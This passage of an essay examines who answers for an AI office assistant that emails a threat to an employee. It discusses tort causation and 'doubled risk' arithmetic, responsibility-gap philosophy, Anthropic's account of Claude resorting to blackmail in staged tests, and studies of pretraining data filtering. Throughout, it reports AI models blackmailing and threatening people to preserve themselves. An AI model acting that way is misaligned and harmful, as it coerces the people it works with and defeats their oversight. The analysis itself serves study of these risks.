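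The freight company's assistant would have made the same kind of substitution. Its email mentions a real employee, her correspondence and a real Friday, none of which appears in a story about a ship's computer. Text matching would therefore miss a plot that the assistant had learned, even though it could expose a threat that the assistant had copied.

### Training again without the suspect text

The most convincing test is to remove the suspect text and train the model again. Tice and colleagues did this with text about AI. Each run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, and a commercial model would need far more.

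Someone also has to decide which text to remove. The keyword filter that Tice's team used caught 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data. If it caught the same share of Olmo 3's 3.15 billion web documents, it would flag nearly 300 million of them. The filter could also miss important text. When Sindlinger's team removed the sentences supporting the facts that their Wikipedia model had learned, the retrained model still got most of those facts right. Presumably it had learned them from scattered hints, or could infer them from what it had learned about similar places and people.

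Tracing a behaviour to individual documents fails even in principle when influence is diffuse. If ten million pages contributed about equally to the 14-point gap in misaligned choices between Tice's ordinary and filtered models, each would account for about a millionth of a percentage point. Removing any one page would have no measurable effect, although removing all of them would have a large one. An influence score could still rank the pages, but the top page would have contributed only slightly more than the page a million places below it.

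### What the law asks

Tort liability usually requires that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. A claim against someone who wrote one story about a blackmailing computer would almost certainly fail this test, because the assistant would have sent the email anyway. The employee's case against the developer is different, because the developer's conduct covers the whole corpus and all later training. She needs to say what the developer should have done differently and show that the assistant would then probably not have sent her the email, but she does not need to identify the document that caused the behaviour.

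Ramakrishnan explains that a claimant in negligence must connect the injury to the careless aspect of the defendant's conduct. A claimant who alleges that a developer tested its model too little, for example, must show that more testing would have led the developer to withhold the model or add effective safeguards. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that claimants will often fail to prove this link because models are so opaque.

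Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the proof they require when ordinary rules would shut out a class of deserving claimants. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, for example, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. Courts also greatly loosened the usual standard in asbestos litigation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), an appeals court reasoned that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude the act caused it.

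In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), the court went further. A sailor went overboard, and the crew noticed he was missing more than five hours after anyone had last seen him. The captain did not turn back. The court ordered the shipowner to pay full damages, even though nobody could show that a search would have saved the man.

These cases would help the employee most if she had strong evidence of carelessness, for instance that the developer had seen its model blackmail people in tests and released it unchanged. Without such evidence, she would probably have to rely on statistics.

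### The doubled-risk calculation

Courts have used statistics in this way in cases about toxic substances. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people develop a disease, but that the figure is 30 among people exposed to a certain chemical. Of every 30 exposed patients, 20 would have stayed healthy without the chemical. If nothing else distinguishes the patients, the probability that it caused any one patient's illness is two-thirds. In general,

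probability of causation = (risk with the factor − risk without it) ÷ risk with the factor.

The result exceeds 50 per cent, the usual standard of "more likely than not", when the factor more than doubles the risk. Some American courts require this. In *Young v. Memorial Hermann Hospital System* (2009), a federal appeals court held that Texas law requires a doubling of the risk.

The rates of misaligned choices that Tice and colleagues measured illustrate the calculation. On the article scenarios, the rate was 45 per cent with ordinary web text and 31 per cent with most text about AI removed. The probability of causation is (45 − 31) ÷ 45, or 31 per cent, so the employee would lose. She would win if the comparison were instead with the corpus with added good examples, where the rate was 9 per cent, because the probability would be (45 − 9) ÷ 45, or 80 per cent. The table gives the results,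 in per cent, for all three sets of rates.

| Corpus used for comparison | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios | Article scenarios after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 45 | 18 |
| Good examples added throughout | 80 | 85 | 74 |

The model and its behaviour are the same in both rows. The rows differ only in the counterfactual baseline, which is the corpus the developer is imagined to have used instead. The outcome of the case depends on this baseline in every column.

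### Choosing the baseline

No fact about the model settles which baseline is right. A corpus with no web text would be useless as a baseline because it would hardly produce a working assistant. A complaint based on the enriched corpus is harder to sustain if few developers were adding such text at the time. In a negligence case, the claimant in effect proposes the baseline when she says what the developer should have done, and she must then persuade the court that reasonable care required it.

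Without that second step, the calculation can support odd complaints. After post-training, Tice's model with bad examples added throughout misbehaved less often than the ordinary one (21 per cent against 34). A claimant could therefore argue that there was a 38 per cent chance that the developer caused her injury by not adding more stories about AI behaving badly.

The choice of baseline also explains how Anthropic's experiments could matter in court without proving where the blackmail came from. Adding documents and stories cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, which gives a 71 per cent probability that any one case of blackmail would not have happened had they been included. Rewriting the answers in its safety training cut misconduct from 22 to 3 per cent, which gives a probability of 86 per cent. These figures come from different tests, but such probabilities could add up to more than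 100 per cent even within a single test, because two precautions may each be enough to prevent the same threat. The employee could likewise argue that the email would not have gone out if the freight company had required a person to approve the assistant's messages.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula works only if the groups being compared are alike in every other respect. Experiments on models meet this condition better than most studies of people, since researchers control the training. But Tice's team trained only one model on each corpus, and chance differences between training runs could be large enough to change the verdict. On the textbook scenarios, the filtered model's rate of 22 per cent gives a probability of 45 per cent, and a rate just below 20 per cent would have taken it past 50.

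The individual case must also resemble the cases in the study, and a small model's answers to two-choice questions are a poor guide to how a commercial agent with an email account will behave. An expert who presented the percentages above as the odds in her case would be misusing them.

A long-standing objection is that doubled risk can mislead when exposure merely brings forward a disease that the patient would have developed anyway. The epidemiology chapter of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for American judges, gives this warning. *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), a post on a law blog, notes that the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, makes a similar claim. The post disputes that claim on the ground that epidemiologists can calculate the risk within a fixed period after exposure.

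For an agent that works continuously, the probability of causation depends heavily on the period considered. If an assistant meets one serious conflict a week, and its corpus raises the chance of a threat each time from 1 to 3 per cent, the probability of causation for any single week is 67 per cent. Over five years, the assistant would have a 93 per cent chance of making at least one threat even with the better corpus, so the probability of causation falls to 7 per cent. The weekly figure seems the right one for the employee, because one email made her ill, and a threat to somebody else three years later would not have done so.

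The formula can also understate causation, because it counts only the net change. Suppose that, out of 100 responses, web text turned 25 from safe to threatening and 11 from threatening to safe. The number of threats would rise from 31 to 45, and the formula would again give 31 per cent. Yet the text would have caused 25 of the 45 threats, or 56 per cent, which is enough for the employee to win.

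Doctors can seldom check for this because they cannot observe the same patient both with and without the exposure. Researchers can give the same scenario to two models trained on different corpora, and Tice and colleagues have released their models, so anyone could count how many answers changed in each direction. But some answers would differ even between two models trained on identical text, so a reliable count would require several training runs on each corpus.

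## Can a behaviour that nobody chose leave nobody answerable?

Suppose everyone accepts that web text led the assistant to threaten the freight company's employee. The developer could agree and still deny that it owes her anything. It did not want a model that threatens people, it did not know it had one, and its staff could never have read three billion documents to find out. The authors of the text, the builders of the datasets and the freight company could each offer a similar defence. Set out in steps, the argument is:

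1. People answer only for what they chose, or for what they could foresee and control.
2. Nobody chose, foresaw or controlled the assistant's tendency to make threats.
3. Therefore nobody answers for it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who finds it unacceptable has to reject at least one of them.

### Learning machines and many hands

Philosophers call the first premise the control principle. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* illustrates it with a driver whose wheel comes off. If she drives carefully, has the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault, she is not to blame for the damage.

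In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias applied the principle to machines that learn. On his account, a manufacturer normally hands over control of a machine with its operating manual, which tells the operator what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because users and manufacturers alike don't expect candles to do that.

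Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Nobody in the building had set it to leave him waiting either. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

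Matthias's argument only partly fits language models. He focuses mainly on machines that keep learning in use, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release unless somebody trains it further. The developer can therefore test the same model that its customers will use. Matthias also argues that the maker of a learning machine gives up some control to the machine's surroundings. In pretraining, those surroundings are the corpus, and the developer decides what goes into it and when the learning stops.

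The second premise draws on a different worry, the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980) described it in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended it to computing and added three barriers to accountability: programmers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and software companies keep ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

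Nissenbaum returned to the subject with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. They point out that different people may define a model's task, pick its data, train it and monitor it, and that many systems incorporate a ready-made model that was already the work of many people. They also think blaming bugs has become a more plausible excuse, since even a well-made statistical model makes some errors. "It learned that from the web" could serve as the same kind of excuse. But they note that as tools improve and standards change, a bug once considered inevitable can come to count as sloppy work.

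### Answering without being at fault

The first premise is much more convincing about blame than about answerability, since people like the surgeon whose patient dies can owe an account without being at fault. Kiener defends this idea in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) using the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who, by bad luck, runs over a child. Kiener proposes that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. The driver meets both conditions although he did nothing wrong. He may only need to tell the parents that he did his best and could not have stopped in time, but he would wrong them if he called it bad luck and walked away.

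Kiener bases this on a principle from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When we fail to do what we had reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A father who can't take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver cannot undo the collision, so the next best thing includes answering the parents' questions. Kiener accepts that this argument is not conclusive, but offers it as the best explanation of what we expect from people like the driver.

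On the philosopher David Shoemaker's narrower view, as Kiener reports it, people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. An outcome does so if they still stand by their reasons for the act, or if it makes sense for them to look back at how they decided and change something. The driver has nothing to change, so Shoemaker does not consider him answerable for the death. A developer is more likely to have something to change. When Anthropic found that Claude resorted to blackmail in tests, for example, it reviewed how it had trained the model and changed its methods. If the developer of the freight company's assistant would have similar reasons to change its methods, it is answerable on Shoemaker's view as well as Kiener's.

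Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, go further and call knowledge and control a "red herring". They cite psychological research suggesting that hunger, stereotypes and passing cues affect people's decisions without their noticing, and that people often invent reasons afterwards. They acknowledge that some of this research is contested. But if responsibility required full knowledge and control, people would rarely be responsible for anything. Vallor and Vierkant favour theories that justify holding people responsible by its effects, since people who expect to answer for their conduct become better at governing it.

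This gives the employee a good reason to question the developer, because a company that expects such questions will look harder at its training data. But that reason alone would justify questioning anyone who might improve as a result, whatever their part in the harm. Kiener's two conditions help identify the right people to question.

His second condition depends on where the obligation comes from. The driver's obligation comes with driving, which he took up knowing that lorries can kill. Likewise, a developer chooses to train a model on text that nobody has read in full and to sell the model for work that affects other people. An obligation to guard against harmful conduct by the model plausibly comes with that business, whether or not anyone there thought of blackmail.

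### Choosing the process

Nobody set out to build an assistant that threatens people. But someone at the developer chose which crawls to use, what to filter out and how much of each topic to include. Once filters exist, using a crawl unfiltered is also a choice.

A common reply to Matthias, which Vallor and Vierkant trace to other philosophers, is that learning systems are known to be unpredictable, so even if nobody could foresee a particular accident, somebody could have decided not to use the machine. Defenders of the technology answer that refusing to use it would sacrifice large benefits, which is a fair objection to a ban but does not affect answerability. Society allows people to drive lorries and still expects them to answer for collisions. Even Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, although he treats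 this as a separate matter.

How much a developer needed to foresee also depends on how precisely one describes the harm. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, considers an oil executive who did not know that a drilling team would neglect certain procedures. He argues that ignorance is no excuse if the executive should have known that such mistakes were likely, for example because the team was under pressure to finish quickly. By the same reasoning, it is enough that the developer should have known its model might act against the people it worked for, even if the developer did not foresee an email about a Friday replacement.

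That became much harder to deny in June 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that models from several leading companies had resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's staged tests. It quoted the researchers' view that this was not a "quirk of any particular company's approach". Anyone who released an office assistant after that had been warned about this kind of harm.

A developer may use the same finding to argue that its choices made no difference, because any other company's corpus would have had the same effect. Thompson calls the claim that someone else would have done it anyway the excuse from alternative cause. If the excuse works for one company, it works for all of them, and nobody is responsible for anything that several people were ready to do.

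A developer might also plead that it did not know what was in its corpus, but it matters whether that ignorance was its own doing. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* uses the philosopher Holly Smith's term "benighting act" for an act that culpably leaves someone knowing less than they should. Some ignorance is unavoidable with billions of documents, so training on them is not automatically such an act. But a keyword search like the one Tice and colleagues used would give a rough idea of how much text about menacing machines a corpus contains. A developer that never ran one has a weaker excuse than one that looked and misjudged what it found.

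### "The original source of the behaviour"

Anthropic's explanation for Claude's blackmail is a test of these arguments. In May 2026 the company wrote on X that it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ...". It added that its post-training at the time "wasn't making it worse" but wasn't making it better either.

Many readers took this as an excuse. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) put the accusation in its headline, though the article also describes how the company tried to fix the problem. Vermes was blunter in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*. She wrote that the company was blaming "the internet at large", and suggested that a critic might ask why it didn't simply take responsibility, since avoiding such traps is its job.

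The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) was more sympathetic, calling the explanation plausible but perhaps incomplete. In its summary, Claude blackmailed people "because we wrote the script". That "we" includes everyone who has posted a story about an evil AI. Thompson warns against spreading guilt this widely, because when everyone is responsible, nobody is likely to do anything about the problem.

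The fairest reading is that Anthropic was describing a cause and admitting a failure. In the company's fuller account, Kutasov and his co-authors blame the gap in safety training, which they say had been good enough when people used the models mainly for chat and not to operate tools. Silicon Canals reads the finding the same way. The remark that post-training was not making the behaviour better admits the same failure more briefly. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* also quotes the next part of the thread, where the company describes what it changed.

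Anthropic therefore did much of what an answerable party should do. It investigated, published an explanation and changed its training. According to Kutasov and colleagues, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. This counts against the second premise because it shows that the developer could control the behaviour once it looked for it. But that control has limits, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after training on scenarios similar to the test, yet misbehaved much more often than later models in very different situations.

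Part of the criticism still holds. The statement on X mentions internet text and post-training but omits the step in between, in which Anthropic decided what to train Claude on. Even if the behaviour originally came from internet text, Anthropic is answerable for it.

### When doing nothing is a decision

The phrase "wasn't making it worse" suggests the position of a bystander. Most people think it is worse to push someone into a river than to fail to pull him out, and they expect less of a passer-by than of a lifeguard. But this distinction does little to excuse those who created the danger. A builder who digs a trench across a footpath has a duty to fence it that other people on the path do not have. The developer that trained a model on web text is in the builder's position, and its safety training serves the same purpose as the fence.

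Still, not everything a developer leaves undone is a decision. An omission seems to count as one when the developer considered a precaution and chose not to take it, or would have considered it if it had taken its obligations seriously. Whether an omission counts therefore depends heavily on what the developer could have known at the time.

Anthropic had probably assembled the corpus for Claude Opus 4 before Turner's essay on self-fulfilling misalignment appeared in March 2025. If nobody at the company had thought about the effect of stories about evil AI, leaving them in was hardly a decision to accept the risk. A developer that has read the experiments since then and still leaves the stories in has decided to accept it. That decision may be right, given how mixed the results are, but the developer should give people its reasons.

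The gap in safety training is a clearer case. A company that gives a model tools knows it is changing what the model can do to people. Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic found this kind of misconduct, among other problems, when it assessed the Claude 4 models during training. Releasing a model after such a finding is a decision about a known risk. Anthropic could reply that the tests were contrived and that, as The Next Web notes, it had not seen the behaviour in real use. That may be a good justification, but Anthropic would still be answerable for the decision, because justifying a decision is part of answering for it.

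It is hardest to fault a developer for failing to add stories about well-behaved AI. Before anyone had shown that such stories help, a developer that left them out had only failed to discover something. Now that several teams have published results, a developer that doesn't try the method should be able to explain why.

### The people who wrote the text

The hobbyist who wrote about a blackmailing ship's computer had no control over who copied her story or what they built with it. If she wrote it twenty years ago, she could not have foreseen a machine that would learn from it, and she did not meaningfully consent to that use. IFLScience's article on Anthropic's explanation also mentions the company's 2025 agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors who alleged that their works had been used for training without permission or payment. It would be strange to take people's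 writing without asking and then expect them to answer for the results.

Her causal role is also slight, though philosophers disagree about whether that matters. Kiener holds that even a tiny contribution to a harm can make someone answerable. Thompson's test is stricter. When several causes would each have been enough to produce an outcome, an act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary without the others. One story presumably fails this test, because it could not by itself have taught a model to threaten people.

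Even on Kiener's more generous view of causation, the hobbyist is answerable only if she had an obligation to guard against the harm. Fiction writers are not normally obliged to prevent readers from copying the villain, and human readers who do so answer for their own crimes. Although a model cannot answer for its behaviour, the people who trained it on the story can answer for doing so.

Researchers who write about AI safety are a harder case, because they know that developers train models on web text, and some have written about this danger. Their work may also affect models more than novels do, since stories had little effect on the models that Tice and colleagues trained. But these researchers have no say in how developers use their work, and publishing a warning is one way to guard against harm.

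Intention would change the judgement. Someone who posts thousands of pages in the hope of teaching models to threaten people is answerable for trying to cause that harm, and would also be to blame.

### What silence would cost

A duty on writers to stop publishing stories and arguments about dangerous AI would achieve very little, even now that the possible effect of such writing is widely known. One writer stopping would make no measurable difference, and it is doubtful that all of them stopping would help, since even bad examples were better than none in OpenAI's blackmail result.

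A duty of silence would have considerable drawbacks. Anthropic's reports about blackmail are themselves internet text that portrays AI as interested in self-preservation. If the company had kept them private, other developers might not have tested their own models, and firms like the freight company would have had less reason to make a person approve an assistant's emails. The employee would also find it harder to show that anyone should have foreseen the danger. Conscientious researchers would be the most likely to obey the duty, while thriller writers, and fraudsters whose threatening messages end up online, would keep writing as before.

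A much narrower duty seems reasonable for people who produce such text in bulk. If a laboratory put a collection like OpenAI's documents about badly behaved AI on an open website, it would be publishing the suspect material in concentrated form, meant for hardly any human readers. The laboratory knows what the documents might do, and it can easily mark the files as off limits to crawlers or put them behind a password. The hobbyist would lose readers by taking the same precautions and would achieve almost nothing.

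Writers also don't have to provide the remedy. The Next Web observes that Anthropic responded to bad stories by adding better ones. Novelists are free to write about kind and honest machines, but it is the developer that needs such stories and can check whether they improve a model's behaviour.

### The people who assembled the data

Dataset builders have more control and foresight than authors, and they take part willingly. A team that prepares web text for language models knows that developers will train models on it. The team chooses the filters and can search the text for worrying material, but it cannot predict what other data a developer will add or how later training will change the model. A crawl operator is further removed, since it collects pages for many kinds of users and may do little to select them by content.

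Dataset documentation can serve the same purpose as Matthias's operating manual. A builder that documents what its filters removed, and what they did not screen for, gives the developer the information it needs to take over control. If the builder advertises the data as free of dangerous material, developers will reasonably rely on that claim, and the builder should answer for it. Cooper and colleagues similarly argue that the creators of ready-made models may bear some of the blame if they leave the intended use unclear.

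A builder could object that the developer would otherwise have used someone else's dataset. This is Thompson's excuse from alternative cause again, and it works less well for the builder than for the hobbyist. A large web dataset might well be enough by itself to give a model the tendency, so it can pass the causal test that a single story fails. The builder therefore owes some account of its choices, though it might be as short as "we removed spam and adult sites, and it never occurred to us to look for this". Whether the builder is also to blame depends on whether it had reason to look.

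The freight company knew nothing about the corpus, but it is answerable for deciding to let the assistant send emails that no person had checked.

Several parties thus owe the employee an answer, which Kiener calls "responsibility abundance". Two people can each be fully answerable for the same harm, and Kiener rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, with each extra person leaving less for the others. The developer cannot reduce what it owes her by pointing to the dataset builder, although the strength of each party's obligation may vary with its contribution.

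### What can still go missing

Even so, the employee might get no satisfactory answer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the responsibility gap is several problems, and that Matthias described only one, the culpability gap, which arises when nobody deserves blame. This could well happen in the employee's case if everyone took sensible precautions.

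A second gap is in moral accountability, which means explaining one's actions to other people. An engineer who wants to explain the email may be unable to, because nobody knows which training text influenced it. Public accountability fails similarly when the organisation is a public body. If a city council ran the assistant, residents might find that the only people who understood it worked for a private contractor with no duty to talk to them.

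The fourth gap, in active responsibility, arises before any harm occurs, when the people who build or use a system do not realise that preventing harm is part of their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it. It seems especially likely with pretraining data. A team that judges its data mixture by scores in mathematics and coding can easily assume that the model's conduct is the post-training team's job, but the post-training team may never have seen the corpus.

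Other philosophers think talk of responsibility gaps is exaggerated. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates one. As Vallor and Vierkant describe his position, we already know how to hold people to account for the unpredictable behaviour of things that cannot themselves be responsible, such as dogs that bite, and we can demand that AI systems do better in future. Peter Königs doubts that anyone has made clear when such gaps arise or why they would matter. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some of them are welcome.

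Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller take a middle position. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would treat AI the same way, provided that the risk is as low as technology allows and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that engineers know what precautions are reasonable for a bridge, whereas for AI this is disputed. Leaving the standard to technical experts would also let the industry decide when it had been careful enough.

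The sceptics are right that it can be acceptable for nobody to be to blame. If every party had been careful, the employee would have no good reason to want any of them punished. But she would still have reason to want an explanation and an assurance that someone was fixing the problem, and having been careful does not excuse anyone from providing those.

Vallor and Vierkant agree with Tigard that gaps in knowledge and control do not make responsibility impossible, but think he is too optimistic about what happens next. Holding people responsible works partly because they mind what others think of them. The assistant can produce an apology, but the employee's anger cannot hurt it. The people who built it could feel ashamed, but they may never hear from her, and each can reasonably think their own part was small. Vallor and Vierkant call this a "vulnerability gap", and it could persist even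 if everyone agreed on which companies were answerable.

Thompson proposes deciding in advance who will be answerable. He would have organisations appoint particular people to oversee how decisions are made and to correct any weaknesses they see, or recommend changes. If those people neglect the job, it is clear whom to blame, even when many others contributed to the eventual disaster. At an AI developer, one of them could be in charge of what goes into the corpus and what the company checks it for.

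Thompson admits that the role is difficult to fill. The overseers should be independent of the people they supervise, but they also need to know the organisation well, and people mostly learn that by working inside it. The difficulty would be acute for training data, because few people outside a developer see its corpus.

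## What cleaning the corpus achieves and what it costs

Anyone put in charge of a developer's corpus would need to know which precautions work. It is unfair to blame a developer for skipping one that would have achieved nothing or made its model worse. Researchers have found that some ways of cleaning training text are good at keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, but the results for preventing bad conduct are much more mixed.

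### From word lists to warning labels

The simplest method is a blocklist, a list of words that disqualify a page. Checking billions of pages against one takes very little computing power, but the check ignores context. A list that included "blackmail" would remove both the hobbyist's story about the ship's computer and a police leaflet for blackmail victims.

A classifier is a program, often a small language model, that learns from labelled examples to score how harmful a page is. With suitable examples, it can learn to distinguish the story from the leaflet. The developer still has to choose a cut-off score. A stricter cut-off removes more harmful pages but also more harmless ones.

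Classifiers need far more computing than word searches, so some developers use a blocklist to decide which pages a classifier should check. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter of this kind for finding text related to biological weapons. The first stage approved any document with fewer than two technical terms from a blocklist, which cleared nearly 92 per cent of the pretraining documents. A classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents then scored the rest. This used 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the model, and the whole job took about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors.

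A developer can also have another model rewrite harmful pages. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safest) to 5 and had a model rewrite those that scored 1 to 3 to explain the risks or the history behind them. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes a version in which the new text also covers when it is acceptable to discuss the subject in general terms.

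Rewriting keeps more information than deletion, but it can still lose some. For example, Maini's team rewrote an archive's caption for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, as a conversation between a child and a parent. The opening, which the researchers print, explains that lynchings were cruel and often connected to racism, but it does not mention Duluth or 1920.

The team turned the worst pages, those scored 4 or 5, into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. It then turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

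Tagging keeps harmful text in the corpus but labels it. Maini and colleagues inserted a warning marker at random points in unsafe passages, so the model learned to associate the marker with such text. When the trained model writes a reply, the software compares several possible continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker.

Finally, a developer can add good examples, such as documents about well-behaved AI, which had the largest effect in the experiment by Tice's team.

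### Keeping knowledge out

O'Brien's team trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens from either the full corpus or a filtered one. They tested the models on biology questions, a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer by itself instead of picking from a list, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects.

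The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, as anyone could try to do with an openly released model. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas earlier researchers had undone post-training safeguards within several hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of the best post-training safeguards, but it did not improve the filtered models' scores on the weapons-related questions.

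The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so an assistant with a search tool could look up and use what its developer had removed. The researchers also acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not very many for a determined attacker, although suitable training text might be expensive to collect.

The experiment mostly tested a cruder filter than the two-stage design. Both filtered versions left out every pretraining document the blocklist caught, 8.42 per cent of the total. The team used the classifier's results only for one version's midtraining data, which reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36 to 4.96 per cent.

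In a similar experiment at Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). The model's score on a multiple-choice test fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the model's already small advantage over guessing. The model did not get significantly worse at ordinary science, coding or prose.

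One of the team's other filters backfired. It added a check by a much larger model, which had been the best at sorting harmful from harmless text in a preliminary test. A developer relying on that test would have chosen this filter, but models trained on the text it kept scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suspect that the test was misleading because a language model had written its documents, which differ from real web pages.

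Newer methods are designed to remove less text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens, which can remove a dangerous passage from a medical article and leave the rest. They found that this worked better than removing whole documents, became more effective as models grew and did not need perfect labels. They have not yet tested it on models with more than about 7 billion weights, and they warn that a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

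The same knowledge can help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because a company that wanted to serve virologists and the public differently would have to train two models. The post describes how to confine each sensitive subject to a part of the model that the developer can remove later. In models with up to 5 billion weights, this worked about as well as filtering, but Anthropic has not used it in its products.

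### Why conduct is harder to filter

Removing text about weapons would not have protected the freight company's employee. Helping someone build a weapon takes specialised knowledge that appears in relatively few documents, but a model needs no such knowledge to threaten a colleague and could pick up the idea almost anywhere in the corpus.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this difference explains why filtering worked for them but had disappointing results in experiments on toxic language and harmful requests. They suggest that a model may need some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. This is a guess to reconcile experiments that differ in many other ways, but two of them give it some support.

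In one experiment, Maini's team trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different versions of a corpus. They taught all the models to refuse harmful requests, after which nearly all such requests failed. Then they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded afterwards. From the third row down, each corpus includes everything in the row above it.

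| Pretraining corpus | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8 |
| Safest pages only | 43.8 |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6 |
| Refusals added | 25.1 |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0 |
| Warning markers added | about 8 |

Keeping only the safest pages was worse than not filtering at all. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. The other methods helped, but the team added them one after another, so the table does not show how much each would help by itself. The markers had to be there from the start, because about 30 per cent of harmful requests succeeded when the team introduced them only in fine-tuning.

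These results matter to any firm that fine-tunes a model on its own records, since even harmless training can weaken safeguards. But the improvement may depend on the kind of attack. O'Brien's team tested some of the same models and found that filtered models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Prompts that included examples of the unwanted behaviour could also get the filtered models to produce it.

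In the other experiment, reported in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion weights on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, to which they deliberately added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised the share of 4chan text in steps from 0 to 25 per cent.

They expected the abusive text to help the model form a separate concept of toxicity. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in its internal activity. It has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as

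E*ᵢ* = max |v*ᵢ* · v*ⱼ*|, taken over every other concept *j*,

where each v is a direction of length 1. The result is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell sharply when the researchers added more examples of it.

A concept is easier to suppress when it is less entangled with others. A technique called steering shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity as the model generates text. If toxicity overlaps with other concepts, steering damages those as well. The table shows the toxicity of the models' output on one set of prompts, as rated by an automatic tool from 0 to 100.

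| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on abusive 4chan posts was more toxic than the other model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment, though only slightly after fine-tuning on conversations. Strong steering also made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained on 4chan. When 4chan text made up more than 10 per cent of the training data, toxicity after steering began to rise again.

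The experiment shows that a developer cannot judge a corpus by the base model alone. It is not enough to conclude that developers should add abuse to their corpora, because the models were very small, and a developer that added the posts but did little post-training would end up with a worse product. Neither experiment tested whether a model would threaten someone on its own initiative, so they are only indirectly relevant to the employee's case.

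### What filters throw away

The makers of C4, the "clean" corpus in Li's experiment, filtered it with a list of sexual words. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Jesse Dodge and others documented in 2021 that such lists removed harmless mentions of body parts and identities, along with non-pornographic writing by gay and transgender people, sex educators and sex workers.

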